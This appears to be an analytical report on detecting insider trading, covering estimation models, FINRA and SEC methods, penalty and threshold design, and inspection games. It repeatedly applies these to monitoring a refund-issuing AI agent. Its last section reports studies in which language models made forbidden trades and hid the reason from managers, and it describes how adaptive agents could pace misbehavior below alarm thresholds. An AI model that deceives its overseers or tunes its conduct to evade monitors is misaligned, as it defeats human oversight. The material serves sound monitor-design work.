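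Unusually low price impact would be a poor warning sign for a monitor, because it mostly indicates a busy day, and nearly all busy days involve no insider trading. Looking where insiders have less cover, such as the options market, is more promising. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that option volume and the volatility implied by option prices both rose when insiders traded, as theory predicts. The most informative measures compared option volume with stock volume. Insiders made up more than 30% of option volume on the days they traded, so other people's trades hid them less well than in the stock market. Even so, the measures were less revealing when the insider was an experienced trader.

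An observer can also detect hidden trading better by knowing more about what should be moving the price. *Trading ahead of Barbarians' arrival at the gate* (Chabakauri, 2025) found that corporate insiders, such as executives, detect activist investors' trades better than other traders do. Insiders know their company's prospects, so they can tell when those prospects don't explain unusual trading in its shares. They tend to keep their shares before an activist's stake becomes public, which lets them profit from the coming price rise.

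## How much insider trading escapes, and how is the rest found?

Prosecuted cases give a distorted picture of insiders in general, because a regulator finds more of whatever it looks for.

Suppose 1,000 insiders trade in a year. Half buy heavily just before the news, and half spread small purchases over several weeks. If the regulator catches 25% of the heavy buyers and 5% of the careful ones, it brings 150 cases, 125 of them against heavy buyers. A researcher who read the case files would conclude that five in six insiders are reckless. If the regulator later learned to catch 15% of the careful ones, the researcher would conclude that insiders had become more cautious, even though none had changed.

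Patel and Putniņš (2021) argue in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* that this problem helps explain why studies of prosecuted insiders disagree about which market measures detect insider trading. If a price rise before an announcement makes prosecution more likely, prosecuted insiders will seem to move prices even if most insiders don't. One of their examples is Ahern's study of short-lived information, which included some cases involving the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises US brokers and looks for abnormal trading. Once Ahern accounted for FINRA's involvement, only order imbalance still indicated insider trading.

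### Estimating the cases nobody caught

Patel and Putniņš try to correct for this with detection-controlled estimation, a method that the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed and applied to tax evasion and to safety violations at nuclear plants. It uses two equations for each company announcement:

V = 1/(1 + e^(−a·x)) and D = 1/(1 + e^(−b·z)).

V is the probability that someone traded illegally before the announcement. D is the probability that the authorities detect and prosecute the trading if it happened. The lists x and z contain characteristics of the announcement, such as how heavily the stock trades, and a and b are the weights to estimate. Both equations use the logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then faster, then flattens as it nears 100%.

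Researchers see only whether a prosecution followed. Assuming that the authorities never prosecute anyone when there was no insider trading, the probability of a prosecution is V × D. The remaining probability, 1 − VD, covers both honest announcements and violations that escaped. The method chooses the weights that maximize

log L = Σ log(VD) over prosecuted announcements + Σ log(1 − VD) over all others.

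The main difficulty is that V and D appear in this formula only as a product. If 30 of 1,000 otherwise identical mergers lead to prosecutions, every row of the table fits that count equally well.

| Mergers with insider trading | Share of these prosecuted | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| 200 | 15% | 30 |
| 60 | 50% | 30 |
| 30 | 100% | 30 |

To choose between the rows, researchers need something that changes one probability but not the other. A regulator's budget might do this, if a larger budget helps the regulator catch more insiders but doesn't affect how often insiders trade. Suppose the budget grows and prosecutions rise from 10 to 20 per 1,000 mergers. The detection rate must have doubled, but it could have gone from 5% to 10% or from 25% to 50%.

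A second increase of the same size could help show whether detection started at 5% or 25%. Under the logistic equation, it would raise prosecutions to about 38 if detection had started at 5%, but only to 30 if it had started at 25%, because the curve would already be flattening. With 1,000 mergers, a count of this size varies by five or six through chance alone, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. If detection does not follow a logistic curve, the comparison could give the wrong answer however many mergers there are.

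A single variable of this kind shows how detection varies, but the estimated level of detection still depends on the assumed curve, unless the data include mergers where insider trading, or its prosecution, is almost certain. Patel and Putniņš make a stronger claim, that one such variable identifies the model without assumptions about distributions. An AI company can avoid relying on a curve by planting test cases and counting how many its monitor catches, but a securities regulator has no such list of known violations.

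### One merger in five

Patel and Putniņš collected 453 prosecuted cases from SEC and Department of Justice filings. The cases cover 365 mergers and acquisitions and 88 quarterly earnings announcements between 1996 and 2016. They compared these with every other merger and earnings announcement by US-listed companies in those years, a total of 6,712 mergers and about 162,700 earnings announcements.

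The equation for insider trading includes some variables that the equation for detection leaves out, such as the stock's usual trading volume and the size of the price jump when the news came out. Only the detection equation includes unusual price and volume movements on the day before the announcement, the regulators' budget, and the number of prosecutions over the following year. Patel and Putniņš reason that an insider has to decide whether to trade before he can observe most of these detection variables.

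| | Mergers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share with insider trading (V) | 19.8% | 5.1% |
| Estimated chance of prosecution (D) | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| Product of the two estimates | 2.7% | 0.72% |
| Actual share prosecuted | 5.4% | 0.05% |

Insider trading occurs before an estimated one in five mergers (95% confidence interval 16% to 23%) and one in 20 earnings announcements (3% to 9%). The authorities prosecute an estimated 15% of these cases.

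The results also support the idea that conspicuous insider trading is over-represented among prosecuted cases. When trading volume on the day before a merger announcement was one standard deviation higher, the estimated chance of prosecution was higher by 29% of its average. Insider trading itself was more common in heavily traded stocks, where it is easier to hide.

For mergers, the chance of prosecution rose from 5% in 1996 to 30% in 2007, then fell to about 10% during the financial crisis. Because this chance varies, a rise in prosecutions can mean better enforcement, more insider trading or both.

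### How far to trust the estimates

The last two rows of the table should roughly agree. For mergers, the model predicts about half as many prosecutions as there were, or somewhat more by Patel and Putniņš's own calculation of 3% to 4%. For earnings, the predicted rate is 13 times too high, though they call it close to the actual rate because both are below 1%.

The mismatch changes the estimate of how much insider trading escapes. If 5.1% of earnings announcements involved insider trading, there were about 8,200 such announcements, and the 88 prosecutions amount to 1% of them instead of 14%. The same calculation for mergers gives 28%. Some difference is expected because D is an average over all announcements, including those with no insider trading, but these gaps are very large.

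One possible cause is how Patel and Putniņš sampled their data. To save computing time, they fitted the model to 1,000 smaller samples, and in each one prosecuted cases made up 10% of the announcements. For earnings announcements, that is about 185 times their real share. They describe no correction for this, and without one the model will tend to overestimate V, D or both.

The variables that are supposed to affect only detection are also questionable. An insider's own trades can cause unusual volume before an announcement, as happened when hackers traded on stolen press releases. Larger enforcement budgets may deter insiders as well as help catch them. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that insiders respond to changes in legal risk, but the model has to assume that they don't respond to changes in these budgets.

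Patel and Putniņš ran two further checks. In the first, they compared their yearly estimates with the number of informal inquiries (suspected cases that regulators looked into but did not prosecute). The correlation was about 0.3 for both kinds of announcement. They call this strong, but with 21 years of data, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five.

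For the second check, Patel and Putniņš split announcements into those with high and low estimated probabilities of insider trading, and looked at trading over the five days before the news. For earnings, the high group had more unusual volume, as expected. For mergers, it had much less, $9 million against $47 million in the low group, and a smaller price rise. They point out that companies in the high group were smaller, worth about $600 million on average against $2 billion. That gap is too small to explain the difference in volume. The test is hard to interpret anyway, because volume would also be low if insiders hid their trading well.

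The headline figures barely change when Patel and Putniņš drop variables one at a time or define them differently. This suggests that the figures don't depend much on the choice of variables, but these checks don't test the logistic curves, which stay the same throughout.

Other evidence makes it plausible that most insider trading goes unpunished. From 2003 onward, regulators opened 776 to 980 informal inquiries a year, while the SEC brought about 50 prosecutions a year, though some of the suspects were presumably innocent. Patel and Putniņš also cite a study by Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam that found abnormal options trading before 25% of mergers. Rumors could explain some of that trading, and the study would not detect insiders who bought only shares.

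The 15% figure is much less certain than the general conclusion, and it is a weak check on the model that Ma and colleagues compared with it. It also measures prosecution, so it doesn't distinguish insiders whom the regulator noticed but could not convict from those nobody noticed.

Bondarenko and Muravyev, whose abstract appears in Quantpedia's *How Common is Insider Trading?*, study insider trading without relying on caught cases. They start with the fact that option trades predict stock returns, then use the arrest of the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, which began a campaign of prosecutions, to investigate how much of that predictive power came from insiders.

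### How regulators find cases

FINRA monitors US markets under contract with the exchanges. It handled an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to its *Key Statistics*. About 65 people there work on detecting insider trading and a related abuse called front running, according to FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024). In 2023, they sent more than 450 insider trading referrals to the SEC and other authorities.

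The SEC brought only 32 insider trading actions in fiscal year 2025, or 7% of all its enforcement actions, according to the National Law Review. Comparing this with the number of referrals is inexact because the figures cover different years, several referrals can concern one scheme, and some go to other agencies. Still, most referrals probably do not lead to an SEC case.

The simplest method is an alert on abnormal trading. Patel and Putniņš describe a FINRA system called SONAR, which looks for unusual prices and volumes in real time and matches them with company filings. Like the refund shop's threshold, this kind of alert misses anyone who trades in small amounts or on a busy day.

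FINRA's investigators can do better because they also work backward from the news. Braine explains in *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* that FINRA looks each day for news that has significantly moved a company's securities, then examines who traded beforehand. Investigators narrow millions of trades to the most suspicious accounts. They ask each company which people knew the news in advance, and use social media and data on who lives near whom to look for links between those people and the traders. An investigation takes six to eight months.

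Even a small trade can attract attention in such a review, but only if it is well timed and the trader has some connection to a person who knew. FINRA's *Fraud Stoppers* (2022) describes a case in which investigators sent a drug company's chief financial officer a list of people who had traded profitably before good news about a cancer drug. His girlfriend, who lived with him, was on the list, but he did not disclose the relationship. The SEC later charged them both.

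Asking questions can also produce evidence. Braine describes a Houston man who made about $1.7 million by buying shares in TravelCenters after learning from his wife, a manager at BP, that BP planned to acquire the company. When FINRA sent BP a routine-looking request for information, his wife mentioned it to him, and a week later he confessed to her. She told her supervisor, and BP's lawyers told FINRA.

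### Linking one trader's record across many stocks

Reviewing a single announcement provides little evidence against someone who made one small, lucky purchase, so the SEC also starts with traders instead of news. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), SEC staff search trading records for people whose purchases across many stocks look suspicious, identify relationships among them, and then ask what source of information they might share.

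Comparing trades with later news becomes powerful when an insider trades repeatedly. Suppose an ordinary trader makes 200 purchases over several years, and each has a 1% chance of coming shortly before news that raises the price. On average, he makes two well-timed purchases. Among a million such traders, about 40 would make ten or more by luck, but almost certainly none would make 15. An insider with 15 well-timed purchases therefore stands out, even if each one was small and fell on a busy day, because the comparison shows a pattern that wasn't visible in the orders alone.

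An innocent investor may have been lucky or may specialize in likely takeover targets, so investigators still need to find a common source.

The SEC's Analysis and Detection Center does much of this work. Fortune (2016) reported that it searched billions of rows of trading data going back 15 years. By then, the center had produced nine cases since 2014, about 7% of the SEC's insider trading cases, and FINRA referrals were a more common starting point. One of its tools, ARTEMIS, combines trading histories with account holders' details to analyze many companies and traders together (Law360). In July 2022, the SEC (2022) charged nine people in three schemes that the center had found, who allegedly made more than $6.8 million. Freshfields' *From Patterns to Proof* (2026) discusses a larger case against 21 people, which the SEC built on trades before more than a dozen deals over several years.

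This approach catches some people who deliberately kept their trades small. FINRA describes a compliance analyst at an investment bank whom the SEC charged in 2021 with trading on at least 45 events involving the bank's clients. He used accounts in his parents' names and avoided large trades. He made about $471,000, or roughly $10,500 per event. The small trades were less conspicuous, but each additional event gave investigators another chance to notice the timing.

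Cases like his show that small trades can lead to charges, but not that they usually do. Freshfields says the idea of escaping detection by acting indirectly or over long periods is "increasingly untenable". It doesn't estimate how many people escape this way, and it has some interest in making the claim because it advises clients on compliance.

This kind of search also depends on knowing who placed each order. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and FINRA finished building a database of orders across all US markets in July 2024. FINRA says the database lets it find suspicious trades in near real time. But the SEC has since allowed the operators to remove names, addresses and other personal details. After spotting a pattern, regulators still have to request some of this information from brokers through "electronic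 blue sheets", a system from the late 1980s, to learn who was behind it. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) counts the end of personal data reporting as progress, and the concept release lists privacy and cybersecurity among the reasons for reviewing the system.

### What tips add

A tip can expose an insider whose trades look ordinary by every statistical measure, because the informant knows something that is not in the trading data. Since July 2010, the SEC has had a whistleblower program that pays people who report violations and gives them more protection from retaliation. Patel and Putniņš note that the program had received more than 14,000 tips by 2016, about 1,000 of them on insider trading. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* reports that 48 whistleblowers received about $60 million that year for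 tips about violations of all kinds.

Patel and Putniņš estimate that the program roughly tripled the chance of prosecution for insider trading before earnings announcements. They also estimate that the share of earnings announcements with insider trading fell from more than 10% to less than 5% over the same period, and that the share of mergers with insider trading fell from 27% in 2010 to 21% in 2016. They found no increase in detection for mergers that they could attribute to the program; the estimated effect was negative but imprecise.

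The evidence that detection tripled is indirect. Patel and Putniņš's figures imply that the authorities prosecuted insider trading on about 6 in 10,000 earnings announcements before the program and fewer than 4 in 10,000 afterward. The model explains this drop by a fall in insider trading that outweighed the improvement in detection. But prosecutions could also have dropped because detection got worse, or because delays pushed some cases past 2017, where the data end. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the program's effect from that of the campaign of prosecutions that followed Rajaratnam's arrest.

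Kacperczyk and Pagnotta find that insiders exposed by whistleblowers cut their trades more sharply after 2010 than other insiders did. This is better evidence of deterrence because it compares two groups of insiders.

The hardest insider to find is someone who makes one modest trade through an account with no visible link to the source of the information. His trade triggers no alert, and he has no history of well-timed trades for the SEC to find. He will probably keep his profit unless he panics when FINRA starts asking questions or tells someone who reports him.

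## Where should a monitor set its threshold against someone who adapts to it?

Insiders adapt to legal risk, so a monitor can't choose its threshold from past misbehavior alone, because the next offender may respond to the new threshold. The refund shop's first table didn't account for this. It used the same 14 deliberate refunds on the agent's bad days wherever the shop set the alarm.

Suppose instead that the agent gains one point for each deliberate refund, but on a day with an alarm it gains nothing and loses 30 points. If it knows the threshold and the distribution of honest mistakes, these amounts earn it the most:

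| Alarm when the count exceeds | False positive rate | Deliberate refunds per day | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 16% | 0 | 16% |
| 64 | 2.3% | 5 | 10% |
| 71 | 0.13% | 11 | 8% |

Raising the threshold from 57 to 71 reduces the chance of an alarm much less than it did when the agent always issued 14 refunds, because the agent now responds to the higher threshold by issuing more.

A shop that judged its monitor by the share of alarms that are real would choose the wrong threshold. At a threshold of 71, every alarm falls on a day with deliberate refunds, but the agent issues about 1,100 deliberate refunds in 100 days. At 57, the agent issues none, so all 16 alarms over the same period are false. At 64, there are 10 alarms and 500 deliberate refunds.

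Small amounts of misbehavior are the hardest to deter. At a threshold of 64, a penalty of about 15 points makes 14 deliberate refunds a day unprofitable. Stopping the agent from issuing even one takes a penalty of about 110 points, because a single refund raises the chance of an alarm by less than one percentage point.

A limit on the size of each trade has a similar effect. *Insider trading with penalties*, by Carré, Collin-Dufresne and Gabriel, replaces Kyle's bell curves with flat distributions. Suppose the $50 share's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between $40 and $60, and the noise traders' net order is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,000 shares sold and 1,000 bought. Without penalties, the insider trades 100 shares per dollar of mispricing, as in Kyle's one-auction example.

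Now suppose that any trade above 100 shares carries an expected penalty of $2,000. The insider trades exactly 100 shares whenever the mispricing is between $1 and $7.32, which happens 63% of the time. Above $7.32, a full-sized trade earns enough extra profit to cover the penalty, so he trades as if there were none. He therefore never trades between 100 and 732 shares. Ma and colleagues similarly expect insiders to choose medium-sized trades if unusual order flow triggers investigations.

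### Should a regulator punish large trades or small ones?

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (1998), in *The Optimal Enforcement of Insider Trading Regulations*, worked out the best policy for a regulator that wants to protect ordinary investors. The regulator decides when to investigate, how to punish the insiders it catches, and how heavily to tax trades to pay for enforcement. Less insider trading lets market makers offer investors better prices, but investigations cost money, so the regulator has to investigate where doing so saves investors the most.

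The regulator's best policy is to investigate after large trading volumes, large price movements or both. An insider's order adds to total volume, so high volume makes it more likely that an insider was active. Acharya and Johnson (2009) explain in *More Insiders, More Insider Trading* that if the evidence for an insider always grows with volume, no policy is better than a fixed cut-off.

The regulator imposes the maximum penalty for large trades and none for small ones. This gives an insider who has decided to trade a reason to keep his trade small, which he would not have if both carried the same penalty.

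This policy produces investigations but no fines because, as Carré and colleagues point out, insiders in this model keep their trades small enough to escape punishment even if the regulator investigates. The investigations still protect investors, because insiders would trade more without them. But a regulator that judged investigations by the fines they brought in would be tempted to stop investigating, and insiders who expected that would make larger trades.

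DeMarzo and colleagues found that insiders trade most aggressively on news with an intermediate effect on the price, and not at all on news with a very large or fairly small effect. They avoid very large news because it is likely to trigger an investigation. Frino and colleagues say insiders ignore small news because the profit does not justify the risk of a penalty. But small trades go unpunished, so the dealer's spread may be a better explanation. In Acharya and Johnson's version of the model, dealers set their prices before they see the size of an order, so an insider earns nothing by trading on news worth less than the spread.

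Carré and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about penalties. The regulator in their model wants to limit noise traders' losses but also values the information that insiders bring to prices. The table applies their formulas to the $50 share. The last column gives the average standard deviation of the share's value once the price is known, which would be $5.77 if the insider never traded.

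| Expected penalty | Insider's response | Noise traders' average loss | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trades 100 shares per dollar of mispricing | $1,667 | $3.85 |
| $3,150 for any trade | Trades the same amount, but only if the mispricing exceeds $7.94 | $833 | $4.81 |
| Prohibitive above 206 shares | Trades the same amount up to 206 shares, and never more | $833 | $5.19 |
| Rises with the square of the trade | Trades 29 shares per dollar | $833 | $5.21 |

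All three penalties halve the noise traders' losses. The flat penalty preserves half of the information the insider would otherwise bring to the price, while the other two preserve about 30%. A flat penalty eliminates small trades, which reveal little, and leaves the large trades that correct the worst mispricing. Carré and colleagues prove that efficient penalties always have this effect, and that a penalty rising with the square of the trade is the worst of all. Earlier models, including the one by Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, often used that penalty because it simplifies the mathematics.

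Another of their results supports the view that the disagreement comes from the regulators' aims. Suppose the regulator can't raise the expected penalty above $2,000, perhaps because courts demand more proof before imposing harsher punishments. The noise traders' average loss then can't fall below $1,245. The regulator can reach that minimum by penalizing every trade or by exempting trades up to any limit below about 368 shares, such as 100.

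With an exemption, the insider makes more small trades and fewer large ones, and in this model the two effects on noise traders cancel exactly. The only harm is that prices become less accurate, with the remaining uncertainty rising from $4.34 with no exemption to $4.45 if the first 100 shares are exempt and $4.76 if the first 368 are. A regulator who doesn't care about accurate prices therefore loses nothing by exempting small trades.

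The best schedule changes again if fines have to pay for the investigations. The penalty then rises gradually with the size of the trade before leveling off, so the insider is still willing to make trades that the regulator can fine. In the $50 example, fines can bring in at most $833 per case on average. A regulator that relies on this money can't credibly promise to eliminate insider trading, because it would have no income left.

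The evidence on real insiders fits Carré and colleagues' model better. It predicts convictions, and it predicts that insiders trade more when their news is more valuable, as Frino and colleagues found. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, nobody pays a fine, but the SEC wins cases every year. Some real insiders may misjudge the limit or the risk, though, so their convictions don't rule out a regulator following the policy in DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

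DeMarzo and colleagues' aim fits the refund shop better, because insider trading can make prices more accurate and an improper refund has no comparable benefit. Exempting small amounts is risky if the exemption applies to each act separately, because the agent can split a large amount into small ones. Qiao and Xia found that if the regulator is bad at noticing small trades, concentrating penalties on the largest ones can lead the insider to trade more.

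### When several insiders share one limit

A limit on total activity can restrain a group, because each insider's trades leave less room for the others. Acharya and Johnson start with a regulator that investigates whenever trading before a takeover exceeds a known volume V, and always catches and severely punishes the insiders. If N insiders know about the deal, each buys at most V/N shares, so their total stays at V regardless of how many insiders there are.

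This works less well when ordinary trading also counts toward the limit and varies by chance. Suppose ordinary purchases average 10,000 shares with a standard deviation of about 1,800, and the regulator investigates if total purchases exceed 18,000. In an investigation, each insider loses his profit and pays a fine equal to the profit on 2,000 shares. If the gain per share stays fixed, Acharya and Johnson's equations give these results:

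| Insiders | Each buys | Together they buy | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,050 | 6,050 | 12% |
| 2 | 3,270 | 6,550 | 19% |
| 5 | 1,420 | 7,110 | 29% |

An insider who buys another share makes an investigation more likely for everyone, but he considers only his own fine and profit. Five insiders together therefore buy about 18% more than one insider would. To bring the total back to 6,050 shares, the regulator has to lower the limit to about 16,840. This raises the chance of an investigation when no insider is trading from 3 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000.

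Acharya and Johnson also studied a regulator with a limited budget who sometimes faces one insider and sometimes many. They found that the regulator should set the limit low enough to deter everyone when there are many insiders, and tolerate some trading when there is only one. Members of a large group have to split whatever profit the limit allows, and they all stop trading once each share is worth less than the expected penalty. If the regulator raises the limit, a large group increases its trading by more than a single insider would.

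The proof requires a large enough group, takeovers that are not too rare and penalties that are not too small. It also assumes the regulator knows how many insiders there are, which a real regulator may learn only after months of investigation.

The shared limit fails completely if each insider's risk depends only on his own trades. Ten insiders with separate limits of 1,000 shares each can buy 10,000 between them, and an insider has little reason not to tip off his friends. The same problem would arise if a company checked thousands of refund agents one at a time and never added up their refunds.

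A regulator could also weaken the limit by giving up on large cases, since they cost more to investigate. If insiders expected this, each additional insider would make the others safer, and misconduct could spread.

Acharya and Johnson tested whether enforcement gets stricter for larger groups by examining private equity firms' bids for US companies between 2000 and 2006. Suspicious trading was more common in stocks and options when more firms were providing equity for the deal, and in bonds and credit derivatives when there were more lenders. If regulators had followed the model's best policy, larger groups would have traded less.

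This is indirect evidence, because Acharya and Johnson inferred insider trading from unusual market activity. The number of financing firms is only a rough guide to the number of insiders, since each firm brings lawyers, bankers and accountants who know about the deal. We can learn little about enforcement from the result for credit derivatives, because almost nobody policed insider trading in that market at the time.

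### Why inspections should be random

If a monitor can't check everything and its checks are predictable, people can misbehave whenever no check is due. Inspection games model this conflict and have been applied to problems including arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party can manipulate.

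*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for traveling without one is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1.50. If the company checks 5% of passengers, dodging the fare costs €3 on average, the same as a ticket. Everyone would dodge at a lower rate, while at a higher rate everyone would pay and the company would save money by checking less.

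In equilibrium, the company checks 5% of passengers at random and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. The first figure is the ticket price divided by the fine. The second is the cost of a check divided by the fine, because the company keeps checking only if fines cover the cost. A higher ticket price therefore leads to more checks but no more dodging. Cheaper checks reduce dodging without changing the share of passengers checked.

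In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, the city was checking about as often as the formula recommends, but the checks were not truly random. Regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors and avoided them.

The company could eliminate fare dodging by credibly committing to check slightly more than 5% of passengers. Its net income would still be about €2.93 per passenger, because it would gain in fares what it lost in fines. An arms control inspector gains more from such a commitment, because a treaty violation is harmful even if the inspector detects it.

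Avenhaus applies the same idea to a test that can raise false alarms. The inspector announces a false positive rate in advance and does best with the lowest rate that removes the incentive to cheat. Suppose cheating shifts the measurement by two standard deviations, as 14 refunds did, and a false alarm does not harm the inspected party. If the penalty equals the gain from cheating, the inspector must detect cheating 50% of the time, which requires a false positive rate of 2.3%. The required rate falls to 0.4% if the penalty is three times the gain and rises to about 9% if it is a third of the gain.

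Random checks become more complicated when the inspected party can see how many remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who can make only a few visits over many days and catches a violation only on the day of a visit. Suppose the inspector has one visit for ten days, and the penalty equals the gain from a violation. The best plan is to pick the day at random, with a 1 in 11 chance for each of the first nine days and a 2 in 11 chance for the last. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the chance falls to 1 in 20 for each of the first nine days and rises to 11 in 20 for the last.

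The inspector saves the visit because it deters violations only until he uses it. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit to this random schedule, the other party obeys the rules until the last visit is used, after which nothing stops it from breaking them. The schedule depends only on the number of days and visits left, so the inspector does not need to know whether he has already missed a violation.

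### Small losses in nuclear accounts

Nuclear inspectors have to detect small thefts that could pass for measurement error. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) describes the basic calculation. Inspectors add the material that entered a plant to the opening inventory, then subtract the material that left and the closing inventory. They call the result "material unaccounted for". Measurement error can make it nonzero even when nobody has taken anything, so inspectors raise an alarm only when it exceeds a threshold.

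Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 kg for each inventory measurement and 0.5 kg for each month's measurements of incoming and outgoing material combined. The standard deviation is then about 2.9 kg for the monthly balance and 3.3 kg for the yearly balance, even though the yearly balance covers twelve times as long.

Most of the monthly errors cancel over the year. If inspectors overestimate the inventory at the end of January, the January balance understates losses and the February balance overstates them by the same amount. When the inspectors add up the twelve balances, every inventory drops out except the first and the last.

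The table shows the chance of detecting a loss of 10 kg when the false positive rate for the whole year is at most 5%.

| How the material disappears | One test on the yearly total | Twelve monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the year | 91% | At most 11% |
| All in one month | 91% | About 80% |

The yearly test is better in both cases, but not every kind of record has errors that cancel like this. In the refund shop, daily counts vary independently. Forty deliberate refunds by the agent in one day raise that day's count by almost six standard deviations but raise a two-week total by only 1.5, so a daily test is far better at detecting such a burst.

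Avenhaus and Zamir show why a test on the total can still be the best choice against someone who adapts. They assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve, that the thief needs a fixed amount and decides in advance how to divide it, and that the inspector doesn't care when detection happens. Under these assumptions, the test with the highest guaranteed detection probability for any given false positive rate uses only the total. Other tests do better against some ways of dividing the theft, but a thief who knows the inspector is using one of them can divide it differently, which wouldn't help him against a test on the total.

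The disadvantage is delay, since the inspectors raise no alarm until the end of the year and may not discover a January theft until December. By then, the thief may have used the material. Checking a running total during the year, as CUSUM does, can raise an alarm sooner, but it uses up part of the allowed false positive rate before the year ends.

Avenhaus and Zamir also studied a two-period version in which early detection matters. The inspector sets a threshold for the first period as well, and if the first balance is high but below that threshold, he lowers the threshold for the second. The thief also sees the first balance and abandons the rest of his plan if it is too high. These responses make the equations too complicated to solve exactly, so Avenhaus and Zamir calculated the equilibrium numerically.

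Inspectors can also shorten the delay with an extra inspection during the year. Avenhaus considers a violator whose gain grows with the time he goes undetected, and an inspection at the end of the year that always catches him. Suppose the extra inspection always detects an earlier violation and never raises a false alarm. If the violator can see it happen, the best date is the middle of the year, because he then goes undetected for six months whether he starts in January or waits until the inspection is over.

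If the violator can't tell when the extra inspection happens, the inspector does better by picking its date at random from roughly the first 63% of the year, with later dates more likely. The violator then expects to go undetected for only about 4.4 months. Secrecy also reduces the penalty needed to deter him, from half of what he would gain in a full year undetected to about 37% of that gain.

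## Do AI agents learn or use such strategies?

Fare dodgers in Munich learned to recognize the inspectors, and insiders trade less when prosecution becomes more likely. Whether AI agents adapt in the same way involves three separate claims. The first is that a learning system can discover a paced strategy, which has some support from simulated markets. The second is that language models deceive when they expect scrutiny, which they have done in experiments and in at least one real incident. The third, which matters most to the refund shop, is that agents doing real work keep their misbehavior within normal variation. The main incident investigations of 2026 describe altered records and reckless behavior, but not this kind of pacing.

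### Learning to trade like Kyle's insider

Kyle found the insider's best order with algebra. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (Friedrich and Teichmann, 2020) tested whether two small neural networks could find it by trading with each other. One network played the insider and the other the market maker, and they trained in turn. The market maker learned to predict the asset's value from the orders, then the insider learned to earn as much as possible at the resulting prices.

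The insider's first orders were random, but within eight rounds of training, which took a few minutes on a laptop, both networks had settled almost exactly on Kyle's straight-line rules. When Friedrich and Teichmann charged the insider a fee of 1 per share, it also learned to place no orders if the value was within about 1 of its expected level. Fees of 0.5 or less had no visible effect, although in theory they should also have stopped some trades.

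With only one auction, the insider has to learn how much to order but not how to spread orders over time. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) simulates a market with many rounds of trading. The market has an insider, noise traders, several competing market makers, and a trader who has to buy a fixed number of shares by the end. All except the noise traders learn as they trade with one another.

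When Cheridito and colleagues restricted the kinds of strategy the agents could learn, the price moved gradually toward the true value, as it does when Kyle's insider spreads out his trades. When agents had too much flexibility, they exploited predictable patterns in the market, and the results kept departing from Kyle's equilibrium. The simulation therefore shows that agents can learn to pace their trades, but not that they will do so whenever it would be profitable in theory.

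Acting slowly is not necessarily safe, either. Cheridito and colleagues found that strategies for splitting up a large purchase performed poorly against market makers who could adapt if the trader had learned them in a market where price impact followed a fixed rule. The market makers took advantage of the trader's predictable schedule.

Learning is much easier in both simulations than it would be for an agent at work. Friedrich and Teichmann's insider practiced on 5,000 examples in each round, and its training program could calculate the profit from every order. A mistake only lowered its score. Neither simulated market has a regulator, so the insider learns to protect the price it trades at but not to avoid punishment. The refund agent might get similar practice if its training included a monitor, but at work it may never learn which of its refunds looked suspicious.

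### Restraint without communication

Competition normally makes it hard for insiders to be patient. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that learning algorithms can overcome this problem. The paper simulates a market similar to Kyle's with several informed traders, each controlled by its own algorithm. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and earned higher profits as a result.

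How they did this depended on the amount of noise trading. When there was little noise, the algorithms could tell from the price whether a rival had traded too heavily. They learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which made heavy trading costly for the rival.

When there was a lot of noise, the price revealed too little about rivals for this to work. The algorithms still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive order lost money because of noise, an algorithm tended to stop placing such orders before it had tried them enough to learn that they were profitable on average.

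A monitor that searched for messages between these traders would find none, even though their combined behavior resembles an agreement. Small, cautious trades are also weak evidence of a plan to hide, because in the case with heavy noise an algorithm can make them after learning badly from a few unlucky results.

### Lying about a forbidden trade

The best-known experiments on insider trading by language models test whether a model will make a forbidden trade and then lie about it. They don't require the model to solve Kyle's problem. In *Large language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The model was under pressure to improve its results when it received a tip about a coming merger. It sometimes bought the shares even though it had been told that insider trading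 was forbidden, and it then consistently hid the real reason from its manager.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scenario to compare single agents with teams of three. In a team, one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and the third makes the trade and reports to the manager. The agents receive a public recommendation to hold the stock and a private tip about the merger. They are not prompted to use the tip or to hide its use.

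Onyame and colleagues tested seven openly available models under four kinds of instructions, ranging from "ethical" to "ruthless". They also varied the pressure on the agents, for example by describing a threat to the organization's survival or stating a high or low risk of detection. They ran each combination 100 times and used another language model to judge the results.

| | One agent | Team of three |
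|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in the report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
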